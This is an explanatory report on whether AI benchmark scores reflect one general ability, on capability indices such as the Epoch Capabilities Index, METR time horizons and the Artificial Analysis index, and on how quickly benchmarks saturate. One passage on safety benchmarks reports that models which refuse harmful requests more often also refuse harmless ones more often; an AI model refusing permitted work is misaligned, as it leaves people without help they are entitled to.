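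### Why the counts differ

The four studies disagree less than the different numbers of factors they found suggest. Burnell and colleagues let their three factors correlate, and comprehension correlated at 0.51 with reasoning and 0.43 with language modelling. A general factor above the three could explain those correlations, as g does for the broad abilities in Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory. Maimon and colleagues required their eight factors to be uncorrelated, so there could be no general factor above them, and whatever all the tasks share had to be divided among the eight.

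The choice of tests matters as well, even under a fixed rule. Imagine a battery with k mathematics tests and k history tests, where tests of the same subject correlate at 0.9 and tests of different subjects at 0.7. The second eigenvalue is

1 + 0.9(k − 1) − 0.7k = 0.1 + 0.2k

With four tests of each subject, the second eigenvalue is 0.9, so Kaiser's rule, which counts eigenvalues above 1, gives one factor. Adding a fifth test of each subject raises that eigenvalue to 1.1, and the rule gives two factors even though the models haven't changed. A battery of 44 tasks is more likely than a battery of 12 to contain a small cluster of related tests that passes this threshold.

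The samples also contained different kinds of models. HELM covered commercial and open systems from 2020 to early 2023, while the two largest samples came from repositories full of modified versions of the same few open models. Versions of one model inherit many of its strengths and weaknesses, so thousands of them may provide much less independent information than thousands of unrelated models would.

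### Structure and prediction in the newest models

Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, analysed data on more recent systems to examine whether benchmarks based on paid work form a factor of their own, and whether several factors predict scores on those benchmarks better than one overall average does.

The data come from a leaderboard run by the company Artificial Analysis, as it stood on July 6, 2026. Each entry is a configuration, meaning a model with a particular reasoning setting, and 96 configurations had results on all twelve benchmarks. Four benchmarks are economic. GDPval covers professional tasks, Terminal-Bench v2.1 covers work at a computer's command line, and τ²-Bench and τ³-Banking test whether a system can use tools to serve customers. The other eight range from science questions to following instructions. The average rank correlation between pairs of benchmarks was 0.79.

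Zhu fixed the predictions and thresholds before collecting the data. According to Zhu's own file records, the plan was finished 59 minutes earlier.

| Prediction | Result | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| The first factor holds over 50% of the common variance | 74.5% | Yes |
| Release date explains at least 30% of the variance in that factor, more than in any other | 50.5% | Yes |
| Adjusting for release date lowers the factor's share by at least 15 points | 14.9 points | No |
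| After the adjustment, the economic benchmarks form their own factor | Only one factor retained | No |
| Several factors predict economic scores better than one average does | Better with linear methods | Yes |

Newer models tend to score higher on every benchmark, which alone makes benchmark scores correlate. To adjust for this, Zhu fitted a straight line to each benchmark's scores over time and analysed how far each score was above or below it. If two benchmarks correlate at 0.79, and each correlates at 0.7 with release date, the adjustment leaves a correlation of (0.79 − 0.7²) / (1 − 0.7²) = 0.59. In Zhu's data, the adjustment reduced the first factor's share from 74.5% to 59.6%.

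The drop fell 0.1 points short of the 15-point threshold, which matters little on its own because the uncertainty interval runs from −5.3 to 32.7 points. The data are compatible with no drop or one twice as large as predicted. With only one configuration of each model, the drop was 24.1 points. Zhu had based the threshold on a misreading of Kearns, but kept to it after discovering the mistake.

The fourth prediction failed more clearly. Both Kaiser's rule and parallel analysis kept a single factor in the original scores, and parallel analysis kept only one after the adjustment. When Zhu extracted three factors anyway, all four economic benchmarks loaded mainly on the same one. That factor was not purely economic, because Terminal-Bench Hard (a coding test) and AA-Omniscience (a test of broad knowledge that penalises invented answers) also loaded mainly on it.

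For the last prediction, Zhu hid one benchmark at a time and summarised the other eleven either as an average or as three factors. Zhu then fitted a statistical model on four fifths of the configurations to predict the hidden benchmark from each summary, and tested it on the remaining fifth. With ridge regression, a linear method that keeps its coefficients small, the average explained 77% of the variance in economic scores and the three factors explained 81%. Using the factors instead of the average reduced the prediction error by about a sixth. The improvement was clear for three of the four economic benchmarks and uncertain for τ²-Bench.

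The result reversed with two other methods, random forests and gradient boosting, which combine many decision trees that predict by splitting the data into groups. With these methods, three factors predicted all four economic benchmarks worse than the average did. This isn't strong evidence for a single ability, because tree methods usually need more data than 96 configurations, and they were less accurate than ridge regression even with the average alone. But Zhu's plan did not specify a method, so whether the prediction succeeded depends on a method chosen afterward.

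The gain also doesn't show that economic benchmarks measure something special. Using three factors improved the linear predictions slightly more, on average, for the eight other benchmarks than for the economic ones. And when Zhu hid one economic benchmark, the other three stayed among the predictors, so the factors could include information from similar tests.

The structural and predictive results are compatible. Parallel analysis tests whether a second dimension is larger than random data would produce. In the original scores, the second eigenvalue was 0.91, well below the random threshold of 1.57. A dimension that small can still improve a forecast slightly. For these 96 configurations, an average is a good summary, and the separate results add some detail.

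The average also predicted economic scores far better than the first factor, which explained only 11% of their variance when Zhu used it alone. A factor can therefore hold most of the common variance without being the best single predictor.

### Shared formats and opposite scores

Most of the batteries so far measure capabilities, but the 56 benchmarks that Desai and colleagues compared also include many tests of safety, which break the pattern of positive correlations. Models that refuse harmful requests more often also tend to refuse harmless ones more often, so scores for proper refusal and for avoiding excessive refusal move in opposite directions. Scores on privacy and unsafe behaviour fall as capability scores rise. A general factor from capability tests therefore does not measure everything people want from an AI system.

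Desai and colleagues found that answer format predicted the similarity of benchmark rankings better than subject did, but the size of the difference depended on how they divided the formats. With three formats (multiple choice, free answers that a program compares with a key, and free answers that another language model grades), their regression gave coefficients of 0.275 for a shared format and 0.138 for a shared subject. When they divided tests only by whether a language model graded them, the coefficient for format was 0.526 and subject no longer helped predict similarity.

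A multiple-choice version of one refusal test, for instance, ranked AI systems more like other multiple-choice tests than like free-response refusal tests. Similarly, gender and racial bias scores from the same benchmark agreed more closely than gender bias scores from two different benchmarks.

Desai and colleagues acknowledge that these comparisons do not remove the effect of general ability. A strong general factor would make subjects seem unimportant. The effect of format is also partly mixed with that of subject, since language models often grade refusal tests but seldom reasoning tests. Still, the bias results are hard to explain by general ability alone. The main findings also held separately for models released before and after October 2024.

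### More than one dimension

Epoch AI found a second dimension in its collection of benchmark scores, besides general capability. It separated Anthropic's Claude models from most others, so Epoch AI called it "Claudiness". Models high on this dimension did well on tasks that require many steps with software tools, and comparatively badly on vision and mathematics. Such a dimension could reflect a company's training priorities as easily as a natural division between mental abilities.

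The idea that a single dimension of ability explains the scores is much harder to defend when the data include people. Most people find the ARC puzzles easy and do little better than chance on graduate-level science questions, while many models struggle with the puzzles and do well on the science questions. No single ranking of people and these models can match the results of both tests.

A model from August 2026 therefore replaces the single scale of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, with four. The benchmarks that define the four scales suggested their names: fluid intelligence, scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic capabilities, and legacy question answering. Each AI system has a level on every scale, and so does each of nine human groups, from average adults to committees of experts. The expected score on a benchmark is

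c + (1 − c) / (1 + e^−(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ + a₃θ₃ + a₄θ₄ − d))

where c is the score from guessing, the θs are the four abilities, the a's are the benchmark's loadings on them, and d is its difficulty. When the weighted abilities add up to exactly d, the expected score is halfway between guessing and perfection, or 62.5% on a four-option test. A strength in one ability can make up for a weakness in another.

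The four-scale model predicted held-out scores much better than a one-scale version. But the data cover only 6% of the possible combinations of test-takers and benchmarks, so the model has to estimate four abilities from about six scores for a typical test-taker. At first, repeated runs of the calculation produced two different sets of scales.

The researchers had to add assumptions, or priors. One required experts to be at least as good as skilled non-specialists on every scale, and a committee to be at least as good as one of its members. The other favored results in which each new release in a model family was better than the last. Ten runs agreed on the scales only with both assumptions, and four of those runs still placed the human groups differently. The researchers also chose the number of scales, which was four, and runs with three scales did not agree.

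On scientific knowledge, the leading models scored above every human group. On fluid intelligence, they scored above average adults but below experts in six runs, and below average adults in the other four. That comparison is already out of date, because GPT-6 Astra has since matched people on ARC-AGI-3. The legacy scale is even less informative about current systems. The benchmarks that define it most clearly have no results for models newer than mid-2024, so the scale may partly reflect a model's age rather than a distinct skill.

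### What the general factor could mean

Training scale and release date clearly contribute to the general factor, but adjusting for them doesn't remove it. Some of the remaining correlation may still reflect differences in resources, because neither adjustment is complete. Two models with the same number of parameters can be trained on very different amounts of text, and two models released in the same month can come from developers with very different budgets.

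The adjustments can also remove too much. In a group of children aged 5 to 15, vocabulary and long-jump distance correlate because both increase with age. Adjusting for age removes this misleading correlation, but it also removes real growth in reasoning. If larger and newer models are more capable in general, subtracting the effects of size and date discards part of the ability researchers want to measure. Like an IQ, an adjusted AI score compares test-takers only with their contemporaries. This helps a buyer choose among current systems, but tracking progress over several years requires the unadjusted scores.

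A shared format probably inflates some correlations, especially where most tests are multiple-choice. But it can't easily explain Zhu's average correlation of 0.79, because those twelve benchmarks include multiple-choice science questions, pass-or-fail coding tasks, and pairwise judgments of professional work. However, one company ran them all with the same software, which may have raised the correlations somewhat.

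That leaves a substantial common dimension. "General ability" is a reasonable name for it if the term means only that some models are better than others at most things. The dimension does not show that a single mechanism produces it, because Thomson's overlapping elements would produce the same pattern, and so would developers working on every major benchmark at once.

Experiments could separate these explanations better than comparing more finished models. Researchers could train copies of one model on different subjects and test every copy on all the subjects. If extra training in mathematics also improved law and history, something other than developers' budgets would link the skills. If only mathematics improved, the general factor would reflect how companies have built models so far, and it could weaken once they began to specialise.

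## Indices that place all benchmarks on one scale

Benchmark scores correlate so strongly that one number per AI system can summarise most of them. A plain average can't provide that number across several years, because models from 2023 and 2026 rarely have scores on the same tests, and on a shared test the older model would often score close to zero or the newer one close to 100%. Three well-known measures deal with this in different ways. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) estimates how hard each benchmark is and adjusts for it. The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index averages a current set of tests and replaces them as they age. METR's time horizon rates tasks by how long they take people.

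### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

The ECI uses item response theory, which educational testers developed to compare students who sat different exams. The method estimates the ability of the test-takers and the difficulty of the tests together. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks (2025)* adapted it to AI by treating each whole benchmark as if it were a single exam question. In the version that Epoch AI now uses, a model's expected score on a benchmark is

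expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

- C is the model's capability, which is its ECI.
- D is the benchmark's difficulty, on the same scale. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%.
- α is the benchmark's slope, which sets how quickly scores rise as capability passes the difficulty.

Epoch AI illustrates the slope with two benchmarks that both have a difficulty of 145.4. WeirdML, in which models write code for unusual machine-learning problems, has a slope of 0.08, while ARC-AGI, Chollet's grid puzzles, has a slope of 0.21.

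| Model's ECI | Expected score on WeirdML | Expected score on ARC-AGI |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |

A model at 150 is 4.6 points above WeirdML's difficulty, so its predicted score there is 1 / (1 + e^(−0.08 × 4.6)), or 59%. With ARC-AGI's slope of 0.21, the same calculation gives 72%. To get from 20% to 80% on a benchmark with slope α, a model has to gain 2.77/α points, which is about 35 on WeirdML and 13 on ARC-AGI. The steeper benchmark, ARC-AGI, separates two models of nearly equal ability better, but only within a narrow range of ability.

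Epoch AI has to estimate all of these values from the scores, which is possible because the results overlap. Suppose two benchmarks both have a slope of 0.1. Model A takes only the easy one and scores 50%. Model B scores 88% on the easy one and 27% on the hard one. Model C takes only the hard one and scores 73%. By the formula, A is level with the difficulty of the easy benchmark, and B is 20 points above it. B is also 10 points below the difficulty of the hard benchmark, while C is 10 points above it. C is therefore 20 points ahead of B and 40 ahead of A, although A and C never took the same test.

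The real calculation also estimates the slopes and gives a range of plausible values for every model and benchmark. It uses only the scores, not a model's size, release date or maker. In late 2025 the data consisted of 1,123 results for 147 models on 39 benchmarks, at most a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs.

Benchmark scores determine only the models' relative positions, so Epoch AI sets the scale by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, much as Celsius fixes the freezing and boiling points of water at 0 and 100. These two models therefore have no margin of error, and every other model's interval describes its position relative to them. Zero has no special meaning on this scale, so the scores don't imply that GPT-5 is 15% more capable than Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Epoch AI also recalculates the scores when new results arrive, so a model's score can change even if its own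 results have not. Gemini 3 Pro, for example, had 154.0 in an earlier edition and 153.1 in September 2026.

### Linking easy tests to hard ones

Three mathematics benchmarks illustrate how the index stays useful longer than any one test. GSM8K contains school word problems, OTIS Mock AIME competition problems, and FrontierMath problems that can challenge professional mathematicians. The results below come from Epoch AI's 2025 data.

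| Model | GSM8K | OTIS Mock AIME | FrontierMath | ECI at the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 11% | no result | no result | 96 |
| Llama 2-70B | 70% | no result | no result | 117 |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 92% | 1% | no result | 126 |
| o1-mini (high effort) | no result | 47% | 1% | 137 |
| GPT-5 (high effort) | no result | 91% | 27% | 150 |

After GPT-4, GSM8K scores had little room left to rise, but by then other tests could measure further progress. LLaMA-7B and GPT-5 have no test in common here, but they can still be compared through a chain of intermediate models that took overlapping tests.

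Some pairs of benchmarks are only weakly linked. Only five models in these data have results on both GSM8K and OTIS Mock AIME, and all five score at least 82% on the first and at most 7% on the second. Scores so close to the ceiling and the floor provide little information about how far apart the two tests are in difficulty, so the index has to rely on its other benchmarks, some of intermediate difficulty, to connect them.

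Linking cannot replace hard tests at the frontier. On a benchmark with ARC-AGI's slope, going from 50% to 52% corresponds to 0.4 ECI points, while going from 97% to 99% corresponds to 5.3. A couple of mislabelled answers could therefore move a top model by several points. Epoch AI's method allows for this by giving extreme scores less influence. Under its noise formula, a score of 98% determines a model's capability about 3.6 times less precisely than a score of 50% on the same benchmark, so about 13 scores of 98% provide as much information as one score of 50%.

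Epoch AI also includes a model only if at least four of its rescaled scores are between 10% and 90%. A model that scored above 90% on all but three of its benchmarks would get no ECI.

### The frontier in 2026

Epoch AI's data from September 1, 2026 put four models within 1.5 points of one another at the top.

| Model | Release | ECI | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 159.3–165.8 |
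| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 161.7 | 159.0–164.9 |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 161.6 | 158.9–164.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 161.1 | 158.7–164.4 |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 157.3 | 154.7–159.7 |

Two weeks later GPT-6 Astra took the lead with 166, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, although it did not lead in software engineering. The top score has risen by about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, and a straight line fitted to the leading models up to June gives 165.8 for mid-September, almost exactly what GPT-6 Astra scored.

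Progress averages 14 points a year, so Claude Fable 5's interval covers between five and six months of it. The lead changes much more often than that. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports 17 changes of leader between February 2024 and July 2026, with a median stay at the top of about seven weeks. Average progress over seven weeks is less than 2 points, so many of these changes were smaller than the uncertainty in either model's score. Overlapping intervals are a reason not to read much into which model is first in a given month, though they don't prove that two models are equal, since both scores may share some errors.

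The pace also gives a rough idea of how long a benchmark will be useful. The leading models would need about 11 months to go from 20% to 80% on ARC-AGI, and two and a half years on WeirdML.

### An average with changing contents

The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index is simpler. It is a weighted average of benchmark results, and Artificial Analysis changes the set of benchmarks when tests become too easy. It changed the set twice within about a week in September 2026, as TRT Haber's *Yapay zekada liderlik yarışı* describes.

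| Version | Main change | Claude Fable 5.1 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.1.1 | Starting point | 66 | 61 |
| 4.2, four days later | New tests added, GPQA Diamond removed as saturated | 57 | 55 |
| 4.3, three days later | Terminal-Bench and AutomationBench-AA added | 53 | 53 |

Claude Fable 5.1's score fell by 13 points and it lost its 5-point lead, although the model had not changed. The last revision added tests of command-line work and workflow automation, where Astra was stronger, while Fable did better at knowledge work and scientific computing. Both rankings are accurate for the tests they cover. A buyer who wants automation has good reason to prefer the later ranking, but a 53 from version 4.3 is not comparable with a 61 from version 4.1.1.

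By contrast, low scores on a hard benchmark newly added to the ECI do not by themselves lower a model's overall score, because the calculation gives that benchmark a high difficulty. The order of the models can still change if the new benchmark favours some of them.

One practical advantage of the average is that anyone with the component scores and weights can recompute it by hand. Another is that Artificial Analysis runs the tests itself, whereas some of the ECI's data come from developers, who may report only their best results. Epoch AI tries to limit that bias by running its own tests and using independent leaderboards. Artificial Analysis has also raised the share of private tests in its index from 20% in version 4.1 to 45% in version 4.3, so models are less likely to have memorised the answers.

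### Time horizons

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, gets the difficulty of its tasks from people. It has human testers complete a large set of tasks, most of them in software, and records how long each one takes. It then gives the same tasks to a model and fits a curve to the results:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log h − log t)))

Here t is the time the task takes a person, and β is the slope. The time horizon, h, is the value of t at which the model succeeds half the time. The formula is the same as the ECI's, with log h in place of capability and log t in place of difficulty.

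Suppose a model has a 50% time horizon of 2 hours, and each doubling of task length divides its odds of success by e (about 2.7). It would succeed at 73% of one-hour tasks and 27% of four-hour tasks. Someone who needs an 80% success rate would have to keep to tasks of about 46 minutes. The 2 hours are how long the tasks take a human, and the model may need far less time. A horizon of 8 hours doesn't mean that a model can do a day's work in any job, since the test tasks are mostly self-contained and a program can check the answers.

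METR keeps revising the task set. In January 2026, it re-estimated the horizons of 14 models on a larger set, called Time Horizon 1.1, and most of the new values fell within the old margins of error (METR, 2026). But to find the task length at which a model fails half the time, testers need tasks that it often fails. If the model completes most of the longest tasks, its horizon lies somewhere beyond them, and the estimate depends on the assumed shape of the curve relating success to task length. METR had this problem in 2026 with Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, whose horizon it could only estimate as at least 16 hours.

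METR responded in November with a new set of evaluations, described in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that, with these tasks included, GPT-6 Astra's horizon is about a human working week and horizons are doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

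Extending the scale this way relies on estimated human times for the longest new tasks, because paying enough people to spend weeks on each one would be slow and expensive. Time horizons are therefore least certain for the best current models.

The update also includes tasks that call for judgment, and the models did much worse on these. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A task's difficulty for a model evidently depends on more than how long the task takes a person.

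### Whether the numbers measure distances

Leading models' scores rise in a fairly straight line when charted on the ECI, while their time horizons curve sharply upward when charted in hours. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that the two charts show essentially the same progress on differently stretched axes, and that neither axis is the right one.

We need an interval scale to say that progress is speeding up, or that one release was a bigger advance than another. On an interval scale, equal differences in the number represent equal differences in the thing measured. Celsius is an interval scale, since going from 10 to 20 degrees is the same increase in temperature as going from 20 to 30. To say that one model is twice as capable as another, we also need a true zero, which Celsius lacks.

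Epoch AI describes the ECI as linear, so a gain of 10 points should in theory be equally impressive anywhere on the scale. Lewis replies that this equality comes from the formula, not the data. The formula's logistic curve counts a rise from 50% to 73% on a benchmark as the same gain as a rise from 73% to 88%. Other S-shaped curves can fit benchmark scores about as well but imply different distances between them. A rise from 99% to 99.9% counts for 2.3 times as much as a rise from 50% to 73% on the logistic curve, but only 1.25 times as much on a curve based on the normal distribution.

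Lewis considers the choice of curve a fairly small problem on its own, because a different curve would change the gaps between particular models more than the overall picture. He is more concerned that the method assumes all benchmarks have curves of the same shape, differing only in position and slope. Without that assumption, the scores can still rank the models, but they no longer determine the distances between them. The assumption is hard to defend for AI benchmarks, because their makers design them to separate whatever models exist at the time.

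Even a perfect scale of success on test questions may not measure how much more able one system is than another. Running speed has a true zero and equal units, and faster footballers are better, other things being equal, but a player who runs 10% faster is not 10% better at football. Similarly, the odds of answering mathematics questions correctly may rise with mathematical ability without being proportional to it.

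Time horizons seem to avoid some of these problems, because hours have a true zero and everyone knows what twice as long means. But Lewis objects that treating time horizons as amounts of capability leads to strange results. METR put Claude Opus 4.5 at 293 minutes and its successor, Opus 4.6, at 719. If capability were proportional to time horizon, this one update would have added more capability than the whole history of AI up to Opus 4.5 (426 minutes compared with 293). On the ECI, the same update raised Claude's score from 150.0 to 155.0, about a fifth of the distance from GPT-4 to Opus 4.5.

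The two measures are closely related. When Epoch AI launched the ECI, a gain of 5 points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the time horizon. If the ECI rose 14 points a year, the horizon would double 2.8 times a year, or grow about sevenfold. After three years, the ECI would be 42 points higher and the horizon about 340 times as long. The same models' progress could therefore look steady on the ECI but explosive when measured by time horizon.

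Lewis suggests that time horizons may grow exponentially because the time a person needs rises steeply as a task gets harder for them. If human time grows exponentially with difficulty, then steady gains in ability would produce exponential gains in time horizon. For example, a child might take weeks with a textbook to solve a problem that a mathematics student solves in an hour, yet few would say that the student is hundreds of times better at mathematics. METR also found that its own engineers were about 10 times faster than its hired testers on tasks taken from METR's code, so the length of a task depends on who does it.

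One argument for taking the hours at face value is that employers pay for labour by the hour, so a system that can take on tasks twice as long may be worth about twice as much. The horizon would then measure economic value, but Lewis doubts that it closely tracks even economic value.

### What survives the objection

Stretching the ECI's scale doesn't change the order of the models on it, so if GPT-5 scores higher than GPT-4, it still will on any stretched version. Lewis accepts that the rankings are roughly informative. The index can also still predict a model's score on a benchmark the model hasn't taken, because that prediction is a percentage and doesn't depend on how much capability a point represents.

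Rescaling the vertical axis doesn't change gaps measured in time either. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, came out in July 2026 with an ECI of 157.3. The first model to pass that level was GPT-5.4 Pro in March, so Kimi K3 was about four months behind the frontier. Uncertainty in the scores does affect this lag, which would be about three months at one end of Kimi K3's interval and seven at the other.

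A claim of acceleration is more vulnerable, because it compares vertical distances at different times. Epoch AI first reported that the best ECI score began growing 90% faster in April 2024, and METR's time horizon 40% faster that October. Steady exponential growth in the time horizon would not count as acceleration, so this means that its doublings came faster. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to earlier results on four measures and checked how well each curve predicted later results. A straight line for older models and a steeper one for reasoning models best described the ECI, the logarithm of the time horizon and an index of mathematics tests. Progress on these three measures was about two to three times as fast after the change. The fourth measure, based on WeirdML, showed no acceleration.

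By September 2026, Epoch AI put the rise in ECI scores at 6 points a year for non-reasoning models and 14 for reasoning models. Stretching the lower part of the scale by a factor of 14/6, or about 2.3, would remove the difference in pace without changing the order of any models. The ECI alone can't show that this stretched scale is wrong. Epoch AI's better argument is that three measures agree, since it would be a coincidence if all of them were distorted at the same point.

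Lewis thinks they may share a distortion. The many new benchmarks released from 2024 onward concentrated on mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, the strengths of reasoning models. Adding such tests could tilt the ECI toward those models and make them appear to pull ahead. As evidence, he reports that the newer benchmarks have slopes about 1.5 times as steep on average. This is weak support, because the ECI's formula already adjusts for slope. Steeper slopes could reflect the tilt he describes, but they would also appear if the newer tests had problems of more uniform difficulty.

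His case is stronger for the time horizon. METR's shortest tasks, about a quarter of the set Lewis analysed, are single software actions, and most of the others require many actions in a row. On these longer tasks, a small improvement at each step greatly raises the chance of finishing. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time completes a ten-step task 35% of the time, and at 95% per step it completes 60%. Steady progress would therefore look faster once models had mastered the single actions, and the acceleration appears at about that point.

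Fitting one curve to both kinds of task can also lower a model's score when its performance improves, which is a flaw in the method. When Lewis changed the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded at every short task it had failed, its time horizon fell by about 25%. The extra successes made the fitted curve steeper, so predicted success dropped below 50% at a shorter task length.

The WeirdML result fits both accounts. Lewis points out that WeirdML is a single test with a shallow slope, so it has no join between older and newer tests that could create a bend. Epoch AI points out that it allows only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that developers had not trained their models for. WeirdML also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, which makes a change of pace hard to detect.

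There is fairly good evidence that scores on coding and mathematics tests began to rise faster when reasoning models arrived, but it does not establish that general capability is growing 2.3 times as fast as before. Epoch AI warns that progress on other kinds of work may not have sped up as much. A fixed set of varied tasks, hard enough for today's models and easy enough for those of 2023, would better test whether the pace changed.

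### Anthropic's internal index

Anthropic measures its own progress with a version of the ECI. According to the online notes *Epoch AI*, Anthropic adapted Epoch AI's software to build an index that covers about 300 models, most of them from Epoch AI's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Few results connect the public data with the internal data, so Anthropic's scores are not comparable with the published ECI.

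METR examined Anthropic's internal data from August to October 2026 and concluded that, by this index, the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. The 95% interval is 1.5 to 2.8, as Infobae reports in *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR attributes most of the increase to the use of AI in Anthropic's research. It cautions that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, and that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow.

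Outsiders can't reproduce the estimate because it includes unreleased models and Anthropic removed much of the evidence from the public report. Mowshowitz observes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that, with public models alone, one could still argue that progress jumped once, at Claude Mythos Preview, and otherwise continued at the same rate.

Lewis's objection applies here too. The interval from 1.5 to 2.8 reflects uncertainty about the trend on Anthropic's scale, but not about whether a point at the top represents as much capability as a point lower down. If the newest points represented half as much, a measured speedup of 1.9 would correspond to no speedup. If they represented more than the lower points, the true speedup would be larger than METR's estimate.

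## The historical record of benchmark saturation

An index that combines many benchmarks can rank the best systems only while some of those benchmarks still distinguish between them, and few benchmarks do so for long. Since 2018, researchers have repeatedly built a test that the best models failed, seen later models approach full marks, and then built a harder one.

### From GLUE to Humanity's Last Exam

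For each test, the table gives the best score at or soon after release, and the time by which the leading models were hard to tell apart or had almost no room left to improve.

| Test | Release | Early score | Leaders no longer clearly separated |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLUE | April 2018 | about 70 | June 2019 |
| SuperGLUE | May 2019 | about 71 | January 2021 |
| MMLU | September 2020 | 44% | mid-2024 |
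| GPQA Diamond | November 2023 | 39% | late 2025 |
| MMLU-Pro | June 2024 | 73% | late 2025 |
| FrontierMath | November 2024 | under 2% | September 2026 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | January 2025 | under 10% | still separated in late 2025 |

For GLUE and its successor SuperGLUE, the last column shows when a model first passed the human score (87.1 on GLUE and 89.8 on SuperGLUE). This isn't quite the same as saturation because, as Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) point out in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, models above human level may still differ measurably from one another. But the maximum on both tests is 100, so later models had little room to differ.

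MMLU took the longest to saturate. GPT-3 scored 44% in 2020, compared with 25% for random guessing among the four options, and GPT-4 scored 86% in March 2023. By mid-2024, the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all scored between 88% and 89%. MMLU-Pro, a harder version, offers up to ten options and has more questions that require reasoning. GPT-4o scored 89% on MMLU but 73% on MMLU-Pro. By late 2025, the leading models scored in the high 80s on MMLU-Pro too.

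GPT-4 answered 39% of GPQA Diamond's 198 science questions correctly in 2023. In the scores that Akhtar and colleagues collected about two years later, the top model had 87.7% and the fifth-ranked had 82.9%, a gap of nine or ten questions. Artificial Analysis judged the test saturated and dropped it from its index in September 2026.

FrontierMath's hardest problems, in Tier 4, are at the level of mathematical research, and AI scores on them rose very quickly in 2026. Early that year Claude Opus 4.5 scored below 10%, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. By June, Claude Fable 5 had scored 88% on a revised version of the tier and GPT-5.5 about 75%, so the test still clearly separated those two models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 98% for the model it announces, which came out in September. Later that month,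 Astra solved the last Tier 4 problem that no AI had solved, according to henry (2026), in *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4*.

Humanity's Last Exam consists of 2,500 expert-written questions from many academic fields. In Akhtar and colleagues' data, the top five models' scores spanned 11.4 points, more than twice the gap on GPQA Diamond. Those scores are about a year old, however, and models took less time than that to go from failing nearly all of FrontierMath's Tier 4 to solving it.

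These seven benchmarks don't clearly support the common claim that saturation is getting faster, since SuperGLUE lasted 20 months and FrontierMath 22. But FrontierMath's problems are far harder, so similar lifetimes don't mean equal progress.

### ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2

Chollet published his first set of ARC puzzles, now called ARC-AGI-1, in 2019. The solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. For five years language models did badly on the puzzles, while their scores on tests such as MMLU rose quickly. GPT-3 solved none, and GPT-4o solved about 5%.

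In December 2024, a preview of OpenAI's o3, a model that reasons at length before it answers, scored 76%. With far more computing it scored about 88%, at an estimated $4,500 per puzzle. A year later, GPT-5.2 Pro scored 90.5% for less than $12 per puzzle. By late 2026, the test no longer separated the leading models. ARC Prize's *Results*, a list of scores verified by the foundation Chollet co-founded to run the tests, includes five models from October and November that scored exactly 98.5%.

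ARC Prize (2025) concluded that the puzzles had pinpointed the arrival of AI reasoning systems in 2024, but that AGI still required new ideas. The first claim is plausible, because scores hardly moved until models began to reason at length, and then they jumped. This doesn't show that a high score requires anything like general intelligence. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes a network with only 75 million parameters, trained from scratch on ARC data, that solved about 76% of the public evaluation puzzles. Training it and producing the answers took a little over four hours on one chip. The network can only solve ARC puzzles, so it illustrates Chollet's own point that a machine can have skill at a task without general ability.

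The same network solved only about 17% of ARC-AGI-2, which came out in March 2025. This version keeps the format but makes the rules harder to work out, for example by combining several in one puzzle. People without any training can still solve every puzzle. The best entry in the 2025 competition scored 24%, at a cost of $0.20 per puzzle. Commercial models scored much higher the following year. Claude Opus 5 reached 90.4% in July 2026, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026), and the five models that tie on ARC-AGI-1 scored between 91.3% and 95.8%.

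The competition entries followed a few months later, although they have to run offline on limited hardware. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that four teams passed 85% in the December 4 results and that Yi-Chia Chen's winning entry reached 91.25%. He calls ARC-AGI-2 effectively saturated. That is fair when it is used to rank the leaders, but it still separates weaker systems. NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, from October, scored 1.9%, for example.

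### ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3, from March 2026, replaces the puzzles with 135 turn-based games without instructions. At each step the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and a list of legal actions, and has to discover how the game works and how to win. People with no prior knowledge solved all 135 games.

The score also depends on how many actions the player needs. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* gives the rule for each level:

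level score = (human actions / AI actions)², up to a maximum of 1

If the human reference is 20 actions and a model takes 40, the model scores 25% on that level. At launch, the reference was the number of actions taken by the second-best of ten first-time players. Later levels count for more, and thinking between actions does not lower the model's score.

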